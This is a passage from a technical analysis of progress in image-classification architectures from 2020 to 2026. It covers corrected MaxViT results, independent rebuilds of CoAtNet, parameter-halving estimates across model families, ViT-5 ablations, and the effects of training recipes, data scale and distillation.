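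The most damaging error affects MaxViT. In the official conference supplement, Tu and colleagues list MaxViT-T at 83.62% for both 224 and 384 pixels, and the other 384-pixel scores are shifted down one row. MaxViT-S has MaxViT-T's score of 85.24%, and MaxViT-B has MaxViT-S's score of 85.74%. Anyone working from the supplement would conclude that MaxViT needs 120 million parameters to reach 85.7% at 384 pixels, when it needs 69 million. They would then calculate that the parameter count had fallen by a factor of 2.1 since NFNet-F3, instead of 3.7.

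Tu and colleagues noted in August 2022 that they had corrected the 384-pixel scores, but the full results table in the September version still mistakenly lists MaxViT-L at 84.40%, while the main table lists 86.40%. The full table also gives EfficientNetV2-M an image width of 380 pixels instead of 480. The trained MaxViT weights are public, so anyone can check the scores by running them. Hugging Face lists 85.11% for MaxViT-T at 384 pixels, 85.54% for MaxViT-S and 86.23% for MaxViT-L, which fits the corrected main table and rules out both the earlier scores and the 84.40% figure.

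### What happened when others ran or rebuilt the models

These checks are possible because Ross Wightman, who created timm, converted the official MaxViT weights from TensorFlow to PyTorch, the two main software frameworks for neural networks. The converted models trained on ImageNet-1K alone score 0.02 to 0.24 percentage points below the published figures. The weights are the same, so the differences must come from the software or its image preparation. They are large enough to change the ranking of the biggest models. At 512 pixels, the paper reports 86.70% for MaxViT-L and 86.66% for MaxViT-B, but the converted models score 86.52% and 86.60%.

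Google never released its official CoAtNet models, so nobody outside Google can run the same check on them. Wightman instead trained his own versions of CoAtNet and MaxViT, with changes to suit PyTorch. The table compares them with the published originals, all trained only on ImageNet-1K at 224 pixels.

| Design | Published parameters | Published accuracy | Rebuilt parameters | Rebuilt accuracy |
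|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoAtNet-0 | 25M | 81.6% | 27M | 82.39% |
| CoAtNet-1 | 42M | 83.3% | 42M | 83.62% |
| CoAtNet-2 | 75M | 84.1% | 74M | 84.61% |
| MaxViT-T | 31M | 83.62% | 29M | 83.50% |
| MaxViT-S | 69M | 84.45% | 65M | 84.49% |

The rebuilt CoAtNets are 0.3 to 0.8 points more accurate than the originals, while the rebuilt MaxViTs are slightly smaller and score about the same. The rebuilt CoAtNet-2, with 74 million parameters, scores higher than the published CoAtNet-3, with 168 million. Its accuracy is close to the 84.7% that *MOAT* (2022) reports for a later hybrid with 73 million parameters. Revising and retraining CoAtNet thus cut the parameter count by a factor of 2.3, nearly as much as the published reduction from CoAtNet to MaxViT.

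It isn't clear how much of this improvement comes from Wightman's changes to the network and how much from training, but MaxViT's advantage shrinks when the same person builds both models. The rebuilt CoAtNet-2 has 1.14 times as many parameters as the rebuilt MaxViT-S and is 0.12 points more accurate. The rebuilt CoAtNet-1 has 1.44 times as many as the rebuilt MaxViT-T and is also 0.12 points more accurate. Over the ten months between the two designs, these savings give halving times of about 53 and 19 months, compared with 8 months for the published pair. A forecaster should therefore record the parameter saving from CoAtNet to MaxViT as a range of about 1.1 to 2.4 times, and treat the upper end as less likely.

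## Building a record at fixed model size, 2020 to 2026

A record that spans several years gives a steadier rate than the ten months between CoAtNet and MaxViT. Every model below was trained only on ImageNet-1K, without an outside teacher model, and takes 224-pixel images. Most designers publish versions at about 25, 50 and 90 million parameters, so the models fall into loose bands around those sizes.

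### The designs

The plain transformers changed least. *DeiT III* (2022) presents a newer training procedure for almost the same network as DeiT-B. The only addition to the network is LayerScale, a learned multiplier on the output of each block. ViT-5 replaces several components.

Most other designs shrink the image in stages. Swin shifts its attention windows between layers so information can cross window borders. ConvNeXt uses only convolution but borrows design choices from transformers. MambaOut is a later convolutional network with learned gates. RMT weakens attention between two positions as the distance between them grows.

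*CoAtFormer*, an August 2024 conference paper by Chang, Yin and Wang, presents a later hybrid than CoAtNet and MaxViT. Each block applies convolution and then splits into two branches. One branch takes the mean, maximum and spread of each channel across the image, passes them through a small network that links the channels, and scales each channel accordingly. The other branch scores every position against a single learned vector, averages the image's features weighted by those scores, and multiplies each position's features by that average. Because the network never compares two positions directly, its computation grows linearly with the number of positions. Chang and colleagues trained the model at 224 pixels for 300 epochs, following the DeiT and Swin procedures, and mention no teacher, so it qualifies for the record.

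State-space models process an image as a sequence and carry a running summary from one position to the next. MambaVision combines state-space layers with attention. In test-time training, the summary is itself a small model, which the network trains on each image while processing it. ViT³ uses test-time training, and H-ViT³ is its staged version.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisionHOPE*, extended this idea in September 2026 so that the network also adjusts how it learns. VisionHOPE has five memories. One stores content, two produce the keys and values used in updates, and two set the learning rate and the rate of forgetting. Each memory is a matrix M, and at each position it changes according to

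M_new = M(αI − ηkkᵀ) − η(Mk − Mv)kᵀ

Here k is the key, v the value, α the share of the old memory to keep, η the step size and I the identity matrix. The first term scales the old memory by α and partly erases what was stored under k. The second term writes a correction based on the difference between the memory's outputs for k and v.

The memories produce their own k, v, α and η, so an update that enlarges them can make the next update larger. Peng and colleagues therefore limit η so that the first term multiplies the size of M by at most α, and the second by less than 1 − α. These factors add up to less than one, so the memories cannot grow during a scan. Without the limit on the second term, the calculation failed early in training. Removing the limit on the first term did not affect accuracy.

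The self-adjustment has a modest effect. In a small plain version of VisionHOPE, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 81.7% when only the content memory could change within an image. It fell slightly more, by 0.7 points, when the model scanned the image in one direction instead of four.

### The record

Each cell gives parameters, operations per image and top-1 accuracy. The year is the one in which the paper first appeared.

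| Design | Year | Near 25M | Near 50M | Near 90M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 2020 | 22M, 4.6B, 79.8% | – | 87M, 17.6B, 81.8% |
| Swin | 2021 | 28M, 4.5B, 81.2% | 50M, 8.7B, 83.0% | 88M, 15.4B, 83.3% |
| CoAtNet | 2021 | 25M, 4.2B, 81.6% | 42M, 8.4B, 83.3% | 75M, 15.7B, 84.1% |
| ConvNeXt | 2022 | 29M, 4.5B, 82.1% | 50M, 8.7B, 83.1% | 89M, 15.4B, 83.8% |
| DeiT-III | 2022 | 22M, 4.6B, 81.4% | – | 87M, 17.6B, 83.8% |
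| MaxViT | 2022 | 31M, 5.6B, 83.62% | 69M, 11.7B, 84.45% | – |
| RMT | 2023 | 27M, 4.5B, 84.1% | 54M, 9.7B, 85.0% | 95M, 18.2B, 85.5% |
| MambaOut | 2024 | 27M, 4.5B, 82.7% | 48M, 9.0B, 84.1% | 85M, 15.8B, 84.2% |
| MambaVision | 2024 | 35M, 5.1B, 82.7% | 50M, 7.5B, 83.3% | 98M, 15.0B, 84.2% |
| CoAtFormer | 2024 | 24M, 4.5B, 84.4% | 38M, 7.2B, 85.3% | 73M, 15.4B, 85.9% |
| H-ViT³ | 2025 | 29M, 4.9B, 84.0%* | 54M, 8.8B, 84.9%* | 94M, 16.7B, 84.9% |
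| ViT-5 | 2026 | 22M, 4.7B, 82.2% | – | 87M, 17.9B, 84.2% |
| VisionHOPE | 2026 | 27M, 4.9B, 83.7% | 53M, 9.8B, 84.7% | 91M, 17.3B, 85.2% |
| VisionHOPE, plain version | 2026 | 22M, 4.7B, 82.3% | – | 88M, 19.0B, 83.4% |

The asterisks mark scores from networks trained with MESA, a method that uses a running average of the network's own weights as its teacher. MESA involves no outside model, but most of the other networks were trained without it. Peng and colleagues' headline scores for VisionHOPE use MESA and are 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than those in the table. For the smallest model, MESA raises accuracy as much as a 1.3-fold increase in parameters.

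Among models with about 25 million parameters, the best score rose 3.8 points in the 16 months from DeiT-S to MaxViT-T, then 0.8 points in the 28 months to CoAtFormer-T. The next increase came in July 2025 with *A2Mamba*, which combines attention and state-space layers. Its S model scores 84.7%, and its larger models score 85.7% and 86.1%. None of the 2026 designs in the table reaches these scores.

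Peng and colleagues report that VisionHOPE has the best or joint-best accuracy in every size group, but their comparison leaves out CoAtFormer and A2Mamba. CoAtFormer scores higher than VisionHOPE in all three groups, even when VisionHOPE uses MESA, and has fewer parameters and operations. RMT-S, which is three years older than VisionHOPE, has the same 27 million parameters as VisionHOPE's smallest model and scores 0.4 points higher than that model does without MESA.

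CoAtFormer needs an independent rebuild, like the one Ross Wightman carried out for CoAtNet, before a forecast relies on its reported results. Its 38-million-parameter version beats MaxViT-L, which has 212 million parameters and scores 85.17%, and no other design in the table comes close to that. Chang and colleagues' comparison also appears to contain an error in CoAtFormer's favour. It lists MaxViT-B at 74.2 billion operations at 224 pixels, over six times MaxViT-S's count, although MaxViT-B has only 1.7 times the parameters. That figure is probably MaxViT-B's count at 384 pixels, since MaxViT-S's count triples between 224 and 384. The error doesn't affect CoAtFormer's accuracy.

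### What ViT-5 changed

ViT-5 is a useful test of architecture because Wang and colleagues kept the transformer's basic structure and trained with nearly the same procedure as DeiT-III. They settled seven design choices:

- LayerScale stays, as in DeiT-III.
- RMSNorm, which rescales features without first subtracting their mean, replaces the usual normalisation.
- Rotary position encoding turns each token's features by an angle that depends on its position, so attention can respond to the offset between two patches. The network keeps its absolute position labels too, because with rotary encoding alone it could not distinguish an image from one with its patches in mirrored order.
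- Four "registers", extra learned tokens, give the network working space that belongs to no patch.
- QK-normalisation rescales the vectors that attention compares, which prevents sudden jumps in the training loss.
- The projections that produce those vectors lose their bias terms (constants added to the result).
- The feed-forward layers keep their old activation function, GeLU, and do without SwiGLU, a gated alternative common in language models.

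Wang and colleagues then reversed each choice in turn. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points.

| Change to the complete ViT-5 | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove LayerScale | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Restore the usual normalisation | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Use SwiGLU | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Remove rotary encoding | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Remove registers | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
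| Remove QK-normalisation | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Keep the bias terms | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Wang and colleagues write that rotary encoding and QK-normalisation matter more in larger models, but their figures show the opposite. Most of the effects are within the ±0.2 points that Touvron and colleagues gave for DeiT-B, and Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs. All 21 changes lowered accuracy, which is some evidence that the components help. But all the figures in a column share the same complete model as their reference, so one lucky run of that model would make all seven changes in the column look harmful.

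The combined gain from several improvements is not simply the sum of their separate gains. The clearest case is LayerScale and SwiGLU, which Wang and colleagues tested in all four combinations on the base model.

| | Without SwiGLU | With SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|
| Without LayerScale | 83.86% | 83.94% |
| With LayerScale | 84.16% | 83.70% |

SwiGLU alone raised accuracy by 0.08 points and LayerScale alone by 0.30, so together they would have given 84.24% if their gains added up. Using both gave 83.70%, lower than using neither. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive filtering, since both components filter channels. Registers also depend on another component, a rotary encoding of their own. Without it, they lowered the base model's accuracy from 84.02% to 83.90%, and with it they raised accuracy to 84.16%.

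The overlap is milder in a comparison with DeiT-III. DeiT-III already had LayerScale and GeLU, so five of the seven choices are new. In the small model, the losses from reversing those five add up to 0.78 points, almost exactly the gap between ViT-5-S and DeiT-III-S. In the base model they add up to 0.66 points, but ViT-5-B is only about 0.4 points ahead. Adding up the gains that separate papers report for separate components would therefore overestimate progress.

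Copying a language model's full set of components also worked less well than choosing them for vision. In Wang and colleagues' tests of the large model at 384 pixels, ViT-5's settings gave 86.00%, compared with 85.75% for those of Gemma 3, a Google language model, 85.73% for those of Meta's LLaMA, and 85.39% for DeiT-III's.

### From accuracy to parameters: the plain transformers

ViT-5-B is 0.4 points more accurate than DeiT-III-B at the same size. To turn that gain into a parameter saving, a forecaster can ask how large a DeiT-III would have to be to reach 84.2%. DeiT-III-B has 87 million parameters and scores 83.8%, and DeiT-III-L has 304 million and scores 84.5%. The target lies 0.4/0.7, or 57%, of the way between the two scores. With parameters on a logarithmic scale,

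equivalent size = 87M × (304/87)^0.57 ≈ 178M

The saving is a factor of 178/87, or about 2.0, over the 46 months from April 2022 to February 2026. That gives a halving time of about 45 months, but a small change in ViT-5-B's score would change this estimate substantially.

| If ViT-5-B scored | Equivalent DeiT-III | Saving | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84.0% | 124M | 1.4 | 89 months |
| 84.1% | 149M | 1.7 | 59 months |
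| 84.2% | 178M | 2.0 | 45 months |
| 84.3% | 213M | 2.4 | 36 months |
| 84.4% | 254M | 2.9 | 30 months |

A 0.1-point change in score changes the equivalent size by about 20%. Rounding alone affects the result, since ViT-5-B's unrounded score of 84.16% gives a saving of 1.9 and a halving time of 50 months. Errors in the two DeiT-III scores have similar effects.

The DeiT-III scores also come from different lengths of training, 800 epochs for the base model and 400 for the large one. The base model scored 83.5% at 400 epochs, so the extra training added 0.3 points. If the large model gained as much from 800 epochs, it would score 84.8%, the equivalent size would fall to about 143 million parameters, and the halving time would lengthen to 64 months.

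The small models give a steadier estimate because accuracy still rises quickly with size in that range. A DeiT-III model would need about 35 million parameters to match the 82.2% accuracy that ViT-5-S reaches with 22 million, or 1.6 times as many. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given accuracy halves every 70 months. An error of 0.1 percentage points in accuracy would change the 35 million estimate by only 6%.

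The saving also depends on the test. At 384 pixels, ViT-5-B scores 85.4%, the same as DeiT-III-L, a 3.5-fold saving in parameters. Wang and colleagues also tested both families inside the same segmentation system on ADE20K, a benchmark that requires a label for every pixel. The same interpolation gives a 2.5-fold saving for the small model and a 2.4-fold saving for the base model, counting the parameters of the whole system. Classification at 224 pixels may therefore understate what the new components contribute.

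Progress was much faster before 2022. A DeiT-III with about 28 million parameters would match DeiT-B's 81.8% accuracy. This is a threefold reduction in parameters in 16 months, or a halving about every 10 months. Most of that gain came from training, since the network barely changed.

### The other families

The same conversion works for the hybrids. On the line between MaxViT-T and MaxViT-S, 84.4% accuracy corresponds to about 66 million parameters. CoAtFormer-T reaches that accuracy with 24 million, a 2.7-fold reduction in 28 months, which gives a halving time of 20 months. If the series starts with the published CoAtNets instead, the reduction is 5.6-fold over 38 months and the halving time is 15 months. If it starts with Wightman's more accurate rebuilt CoAtNets, the reduction is again 2.7-fold and the halving time is 27 months.

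Among convolutional networks, ConvNeXt-B needs 89 million parameters to reach 83.8%. InternImage, a convolutional network from late 2022 that shifts its sampling points to suit the image, would need only about 37 million, and the later MambaOut would need about 42 million. The saving within this family therefore came by late 2022, and MambaOut did not add to it.

Among the state-space and test-time-training designs, MambaVision-B scores 84.2% with 98 million parameters, and a VisionHOPE without MESA would need about 38 million to reach the same score. The table lists the results, and its last column shows how much the halving time changes if the newer design's scores are 0.2 points too high or too low.

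| Family | Comparison | Saving | Interval | Halving time | With a 0.2-point error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, near 90M | DeiT-III to ViT-5-B | 2.0 | 46 months | 45 months | 30 to 89 months |
| Plain, near 25M | DeiT-III to ViT-5-S | 1.6 | 46 months | 70 months | 56 to 93 months |
| Convolutional | ConvNeXt-B to MambaOut | 2.1 | 28 months | 26 months | 24 to 29 months |
| Hybrid | MaxViT to CoAtFormer-T | 2.7 | 28 months | 20 months | 16 to 24 months |
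| State-space and test-time training | MambaVision-B to VisionHOPE | 2.6 | 26 months | 19 months | 17 to 22 months |

The narrow ranges in the lower rows account only for errors in the scores, which affect the results less than the choice of starting model does. MILA-S, a May 2024 network that borrows ideas from state-space models, reached 84.2% without MESA using 43 million parameters. Compared with MILA-S, VisionHOPE saves parameters by a factor of only 1.1, and the halving time is more than 12 years.

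The rate of improvement within one model family partly reflects that family catching up with others. Measured against the best model of any kind, progress since 2024 looks much slower. VisionHOPE without MESA would need about 43 million parameters to match the 84.4% reported for CoAtFormer-T two years earlier with 24 million. Even excluding CoAtFormer, it would need about 35 million to match the 84.1% that RMT-S reached with 27 million in 2023.

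### When speed replaces parameters

Some recent designers have accepted more parameters to gain speed. Nottebaum and colleagues designed LowFormer, the network family in *Beyond MACs*, around measured running time. They replaced many depthwise convolutions with ordinary ones, moved most layers to the later stages, where the grid is small, and ran attention on compressed features. Their largest model can be compared with three 2023 networks of nearly equal accuracy. The A40 is a server graphics chip, and the Jetson TX2 is a small one for robots and other devices. Delays are measured with one image processed at a time.

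| Model | Parameters | Operations | Images per second, A40 | Delay, Jetson TX2 | Delay, Raspberry Pi 5 | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT-S | 20.5M | 4.7B | 418 | 96 ms | 398 ms | 83.7% |
| BiFormer-S | 26.0M | 4.5B | 348 | 130 ms | 1,134 ms | 83.8% |
| FastViT-SA36 (256 pixels) | 30.4M | 5.6B | 429 | 44 ms | 400 ms | 83.6% |
| LowFormer-B3 | 57.1M | 6.1B | 1,162 | 33 ms | 238 ms | 83.6% |

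LowFormer-B3 has the most parameters and operations but is the fastest on every device. It has 2.8 times as many parameters as SMT-S and processes 2.8 times as many images per second on the A40, but it would be a step backwards in a record based on parameters.

Speed improved at different rates on different devices. FastViT appeared at a conference in 2023 and LowFormer at one in 2025. If the gap is two years, the doubling time for speed at 83.6% accuracy is about 17 months on the A40, 32 on the Raspberry Pi and 53 on the Jetson.

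A design that saves time on one kind of chip can lose it on another. Nottebaum, Dunnhofer and Micheloni (2026), in *CPUBone*, designed a network for ordinary processors, which can do far less work in parallel than graphics chips. The number of multiply-adds in a convolution is

kernel height × kernel width × input channels × output channels × grid positions / groups

Splitting the channels into two groups halves this number, and shrinking the kernel from 3×3 to 2×2 cuts it by 56%. On three CPUs, blocks that merge the depthwise step into an ordinary convolution ran nearly as many operations per second after grouping, so the reduction in arithmetic saved time. On a GPU, grouping lowered the rate in those blocks by 20%. Smaller kernels lowered the GPU's rate by about half, which cancelled their saving. They also made depthwise convolutions slower on the GPU than before.

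The largest CPUBone model has 40.7 million parameters and reaches 83.1% accuracy. It takes 200 milliseconds per image on a Raspberry Pi 5 and 83 on the processor of a Pixel 7 Pro phone. RepViT-M2.3 has 22.9 million parameters and reaches 82.5%, and it takes 227 milliseconds on the Raspberry Pi and 148 on the phone. The tests also include ResNet-101, a convolutional network designed in 2015, which reaches 81.9% with 44.5 million parameters, and BiFormer-T, from 2023, which reaches 81.4% with 13.1 million. ResNet-101 does 3.5 times as much arithmetic as BiFormer-T, but on an Intel processor it takes 31 milliseconds while BiFormer-T takes 178.

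Models can rank differently even on two ordinary processors. LowFormer-B3 is faster than EfficientViT-B3, a network of almost equal accuracy, on the Raspberry Pi (274 milliseconds against 340), but slower on the Pixel phone (124 against 98). Measurements of one model on the same type of device also vary. Nottebaum and colleagues report a delay of 274 milliseconds for LowFormer-B3 on the Raspberry Pi 5 in the CPUBone paper and 238 in the LowFormer paper. That 15% difference is small compared with the gaps between designs, but it would distort a rate of improvement calculated from models released a few months apart.

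## Separating architecture from training method, data and scale

The models in the fixed-size record were all trained on ImageNet-1K at the same resolution, without an outside teacher model. Their training procedures still differ, and the record doesn't show how they would perform with many more images. Changing either the procedure or the amount of data can affect accuracy more than several years of new designs have. A forecaster can find out how much of a saving comes from the architecture by keeping the network fixed and changing one other factor at a time.

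### Retraining old networks

DeiT-B and DeiT-III-B are almost the same network, yet DeiT-B scores 81.8% and DeiT-III-B 83.8%. *DeiT III* lists the accuracy of ViT-Base after each successive change.

| Change | Accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Older procedure, 300 epochs | 80.9% | – |
| New loss function | 82.2% | 1.3 |
| LayerScale | 82.5% | 0.3 |
| 400 epochs | 82.7% | 0.2 |
| Simpler image distortions | 83.1% | 0.4 |
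| 800 epochs | 83.7% | 0.6 |
| Training at 192 pixels, then a short finish at 224 | 83.8% | 0.1 |

The new loss function, binary cross-entropy, made the largest difference. It treats each of the 1,000 classes as a separate yes-or-no question, whereas the usual loss requires the class probabilities to add up to one. Binary cross-entropy suits training images that blend two photographs, because those images have two correct labels.

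The steps add up to 2.9 points instead of 2.0 because the series starts below DeiT-B's published score. LayerScale, the only change to the network, contributed 0.3 points, so training accounts for about 85% of the published 2.0-point gain. The threefold reduction in parameters between the two models splits similarly. On the line between DeiT-III-S and DeiT-III-B, 0.3 points corresponds to a factor of about 1.2 in parameters, which leaves a factor of about 2.6 for training.

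Older networks gained even more. *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) retrained ResNet-50, a 2015 convolutional network with 26 million parameters, without changing its design. The standard PyTorch version had an accuracy of 76.1%. The longest new training procedure, at 600 epochs, raised this to 80.4%, and the shortest, which takes 15 hours on four GPUs, raised it to 78.1%. ResNet-152, with 60 million parameters, had scored 78.3% under the old training, so better training alone cut the parameters needed for that accuracy by a factor of more than 2.3.

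The same procedure did not help every network. At 600 epochs, ResNet-152 gained 3.7 points, EfficientNet-B0 stayed level at about 77%, and ViT-Base fell from 81.8% to 80.4%. The DeiT-III procedure likewise lowered Swin-B from a published 83.5% to 82.2%. Wightman and colleagues tuned one 300-epoch procedure for ResNet-50 and another for DeiT-S, which is about the same size, then trained both networks with both procedures. Which network was more accurate depended on the procedure used.

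| | Procedure tuned for ResNet-50 | Procedure tuned for DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| DeiT-S | 79.6% | 80.4% |

Each network outperforms the other when both are trained with its own procedure. Comparing their best scores, the transformer leads by half a point (80.4% to 79.9%). Before the retraining, it led by 3.7 points (79.8% to 76.1%), so most of its apparent lead came from newer training.

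Chance also affects accuracy. Wightman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with 100 different random seeds and got a mean accuracy of 79.72%, with a standard deviation of 0.10 points and a gap of almost half a point between the best and worst runs. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of 0.14 points, so a lead of 0.2 points is weak evidence of a better design.

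DeiT-III and ViT-5 were trained in nearly the same way, so the halving times of 45 to 70 months between them are a fairer estimate of architectural progress in plain transformers than the halving time of 10 months between DeiT and DeiT-III.

### The same network with more images

Training data has as large an effect. Dai et al. and Tu et al. pretrained their networks on larger datasets before fine-tuning them on ImageNet-1K. The table gives accuracy with 512-pixel images.

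| Model | Parameters | ImageNet-1K alone | ImageNet-21K first | JFT first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoAtNet-3 | 168M | 86.0% | 87.9% | 88.81% |
| MaxViT-L | 212M | 86.70% | 88.46% | 89.41% |

Going from the smallest dataset to the largest adds 2.8 points to CoAtNet-3 and 2.7 to MaxViT-L, with no change in parameters or operations per image. On any one dataset, the two models are only 0.6 or 0.7 points apart, and MaxViT-L is a quarter larger.

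The effect of pretraining data is also large when measured in parameters. CoAtNet-2, with 75 million parameters, scores 87.1% at 384 pixels after pretraining on ImageNet-21K. MaxViT-L scores lower at 512 pixels when trained on ImageNet-1K alone, even though it has 2.8 times as many parameters and does almost five times as much arithmetic. Plain transformers benefit too. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K raises DeiT-III-B from 83.8% to 85.7% at 224 pixels, a gain of 1.9 points, compared with the 0.4 points that Wang and colleagues gained from the new components of ViT-5.

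More data also increases the accuracy gained from a larger network. At 512 pixels, CoAtNet-3 is only 0.1 points better than CoAtNet-2 with ImageNet-1K alone, but 0.6 points better after pretraining on ImageNet-21K. The parameter saving between two designs therefore depends on the dataset. With ImageNet-1K alone, MaxViT-S needs only 69 million parameters to beat CoAtNet-3, a saving of at least a factor of 2.4. With JFT, the MaxViT model that matches CoAtNet-3 has 119 million parameters, and the factor falls to 1.4. Much of the larger saving arose because ImageNet-1K has too few images for CoAtNet-3 to make use of its size.

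Adding parameters can fail to improve a vision model when training images are limited. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) reports a test of three transformers trained on ImageNet-1K without labels. The largest, ViT-g, has about a billion parameters but classified images no better than ViT-L, which has about a third as many. Training ViT-g three times as long did not put it ahead of ViT-L at matching parts of similar objects across photographs.

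Better designs and training can partly make up for a smaller dataset. CoAtNet-4, with 275 million parameters and pretraining on ImageNet-21K, scores 88.56%. ViT-Huge scores 88.55% with 632 million parameters and pretraining on JFT-300M, a dataset 23 times larger. But with Dai and colleagues' usual procedure, CoAtNet-4 reached only 88.1%. Distorting images during pretraining raised its score to 88.4%, and pretraining for 150 epochs instead of 90 raised it to 88.56%.

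### Convolution and attention at equal compute

The original evidence for vision transformers came from models trained on large datasets. Dosovitskiy and colleagues reported that ViT needed a quarter to half as much pretraining compute as ResNets to reach the same average score on five datasets. If attention itself produced that advantage, the move from convolution to transformers would count as a large architectural gain.

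*A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), which introduced ConvNeXt, had already cast doubt on this. After pretraining on ImageNet-22K (also called ImageNet-21K), ConvNeXts matched or outperformed Swin transformers of similar size and ran slightly faster.

In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) tested the claim with far more compute. They left the architecture of NFNet, the convolutional design from February 2021, unchanged and pretrained several sizes of it on JFT-4B, a Google collection of about 4 billion labelled images. Plotted on logarithmic scales, loss on unseen images fell in a straight line as compute increased, as it does for language models. The best results came from increasing model size and training length at the same rate.

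"ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale" reports that its largest network, NFNet-F7+, took about 110,000 core-hours to pre-train on Google's TPU-v4 chip and scored 90.3% on ImageNet-1K, or 90.4% with an extra step in fine-tuning. The paper estimates that, on the same chip, ViT-g/14 would take 120,000 core-hours for 90.2%, and SoViT-400m/14, a 2023 transformer with optimised proportions, would take 130,000 for 90.3%. The twofold to fourfold compute advantage that transformers had over ResNet disappeared when they were compared with a stronger convolutional network.

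The match is approximate, because the transformers were trained on JFT-3B, a somewhat smaller dataset, and Smith and colleagues estimated their own training time from typical speeds. NFNet-F7+ is the quickest of the three models to train on the newer chip but the slowest on the older TPU-v3, where it would take about 250,000 core-hours (the paper prints "250", evidently a slip), against 230,000 for SoViT-400m/14 and 210,000 for ViT-g/14. On either chip, the three are within about 20% of one another. Smith and colleagues conclude that compute and data are the main determinants of performance for any sensibly designed network.

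### Fewer parameters can take longer to train

Near 90% accuracy, savings in training time can be much larger than savings in parameters. ViT-G/14, a plain transformer from 2021, has 1.84 billion parameters and scores 90.45%. CoAtNet-6, pretrained on the same JFT-3B images, reaches the same accuracy with 1.47 billion. ViT-G/14 has only 1.25 times as many parameters as CoAtNet-6, but it needs 3.4 times as many operations per image and, according to Dai and colleagues, over 4.5 times as many TPU-v3 core-days to pretrain (more than 30,000, against 6,600).

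However, Dai and colleagues read the figure for ViT-G/14 off a graph. Smith and colleagues report a lower figure of more than 500,000 core-hours, or about 20,800 core-days, which would make the saving a little over threefold. The difference matters more for CoAtNet-7, which took 20,100 core-days to reach 90.88% accuracy. Dai and colleagues say it used 1.5 times less computation than ViT-G/14, but on the lower figure the two models took almost the same number of core-days.

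The next table puts the large models on one scale, with Smith and colleagues' core-hours converted into days.

| Model | Year | Parameters | TPU-v3 core-days | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoAtNet-6 | 2021 | 1.47B | 6,600 | 90.45% |
| ViT-g/14 | 2021 | about 1B | 8,800 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | 2023 | about 0.4B | 9,600 | 90.3% |
| NFNet-F7+ | 2023 | not listed | 10,400 | 90.3% |
| CoAtNet-7 | 2021 | 2.44B | 20,100 | 90.88% |
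| ViT-G/14 | 2021 | 1.84B | 20,800 to over 30,000 | 90.45% |

SoViT-400m/14 has just over a quarter as many parameters as CoAtNet-6, but it took about 1.5 times as long to train and scores slightly lower. Comparing only parameter counts would therefore show two years of rapid progress and miss the increase in training time. A small network can be trained on more images, or larger ones, with the same compute, so its size is a poor guide to how much compute its training took.

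### The largest vision models

Some researchers enlarged vision models while others shrank them. ViT-Huge had 632 million parameters in October 2020, CoAtNet-7 had 2.44 billion in June 2021, and Google's ViT-22B had 22 billion in February 2023. That is a 35-fold increase in 28 months, or a doubling every five and a half months.

The growth then stopped for at least two and a half years. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes ViT-22B as the culmination of the effort to scale up vision transformers. The largest DINOv3 model, which Meta released in August 2025, has 6.7 billion parameters. A larger vision model may have appeared since. DINOv3 is still much larger than its predecessor, DINOv2, which had 1.1 billion parameters and was also trained without labels.

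A network of this kind learns by producing consistent outputs for different crops of the same image. Siméoni and colleagues started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts and selected 1.7 billion that covered visual concepts evenly. They then added ImageNet and images similar to those in standard datasets. In a shorter test, a network trained on the full mixture scored 87.2% on ImageNet, compared with 84.8% for one trained on the unfiltered images.

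Scaling up also exposed a fault. As training went on, accuracy on ImageNet kept rising, but segmentation got worse after about 200,000 steps. The features of individual patches had become less tied to their own part of the image. Siméoni and colleagues corrected this with "Gram anchoring", which compares the current network with an earlier version of itself. If X holds the current network's patch features, one patch per row and each scaled to length one, and G holds the earlier version's, the added loss is

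loss = ‖XXᵀ − GGᵀ‖²

Each entry of XXᵀ is the similarity between two patches. The features can keep changing as long as these similarities stay close to their earlier values. The best version raised the segmentation score on ADE20K from 50.3 to 55.7, while accuracy on ImageNet fell from 88.2% to 88.0%, so a record based on ImageNet would not show the segmentation gain.

Size alone did not produce such gains. Web-DINO and DINOv3 both have 7 billion parameters, but under the same test on ADE20K, Web-DINO scores 42.7 and DINOv3 scores 55.9. DINOv2, which is less than a sixth of their size, scores 49.5.

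### Small models with large teachers

Few users can run a model of 6.7 billion parameters, so Siméoni and colleagues used it as a teacher for smaller ones. The teacher scores each image against about 256,000 learned visual patterns and produces further scores for individual patches. Each smaller model adjusts its weights to reproduce these scores. They carry much more information about each image than an ImageNet label, which only names one of 1,000 classes, and they need no human labelling.

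The largest student, ViT-H+, has 840 million parameters. It performs about as well as its teacher with an eighth of the parameters and arithmetic. Siméoni and colleagues conclude that training very large models benefits people who only use small ones.

How much a teacher helps depends on the test. Siméoni and colleagues compared two versions of the same network, the 89-million-parameter ConvNeXt-B, one trained on ImageNet-22K labels and the other trained with DINOv3 as its teacher. Both had frozen weights and only a simple classifier on top. At 256 pixels, the version with a teacher scored 0.8 points lower on ImageNet with cleaned-up labels but 2.6 points higher on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions. Its segmentation score on ADE20K was 46.3, compared with 26.5 for the version trained on labels. The two versions also learned from different images, so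 the teacher may not be the only cause of these differences. On ImageNet itself, the clearest measure of a teacher's effect is still the 1.6 points that one added to DeiT-B over 300 epochs.

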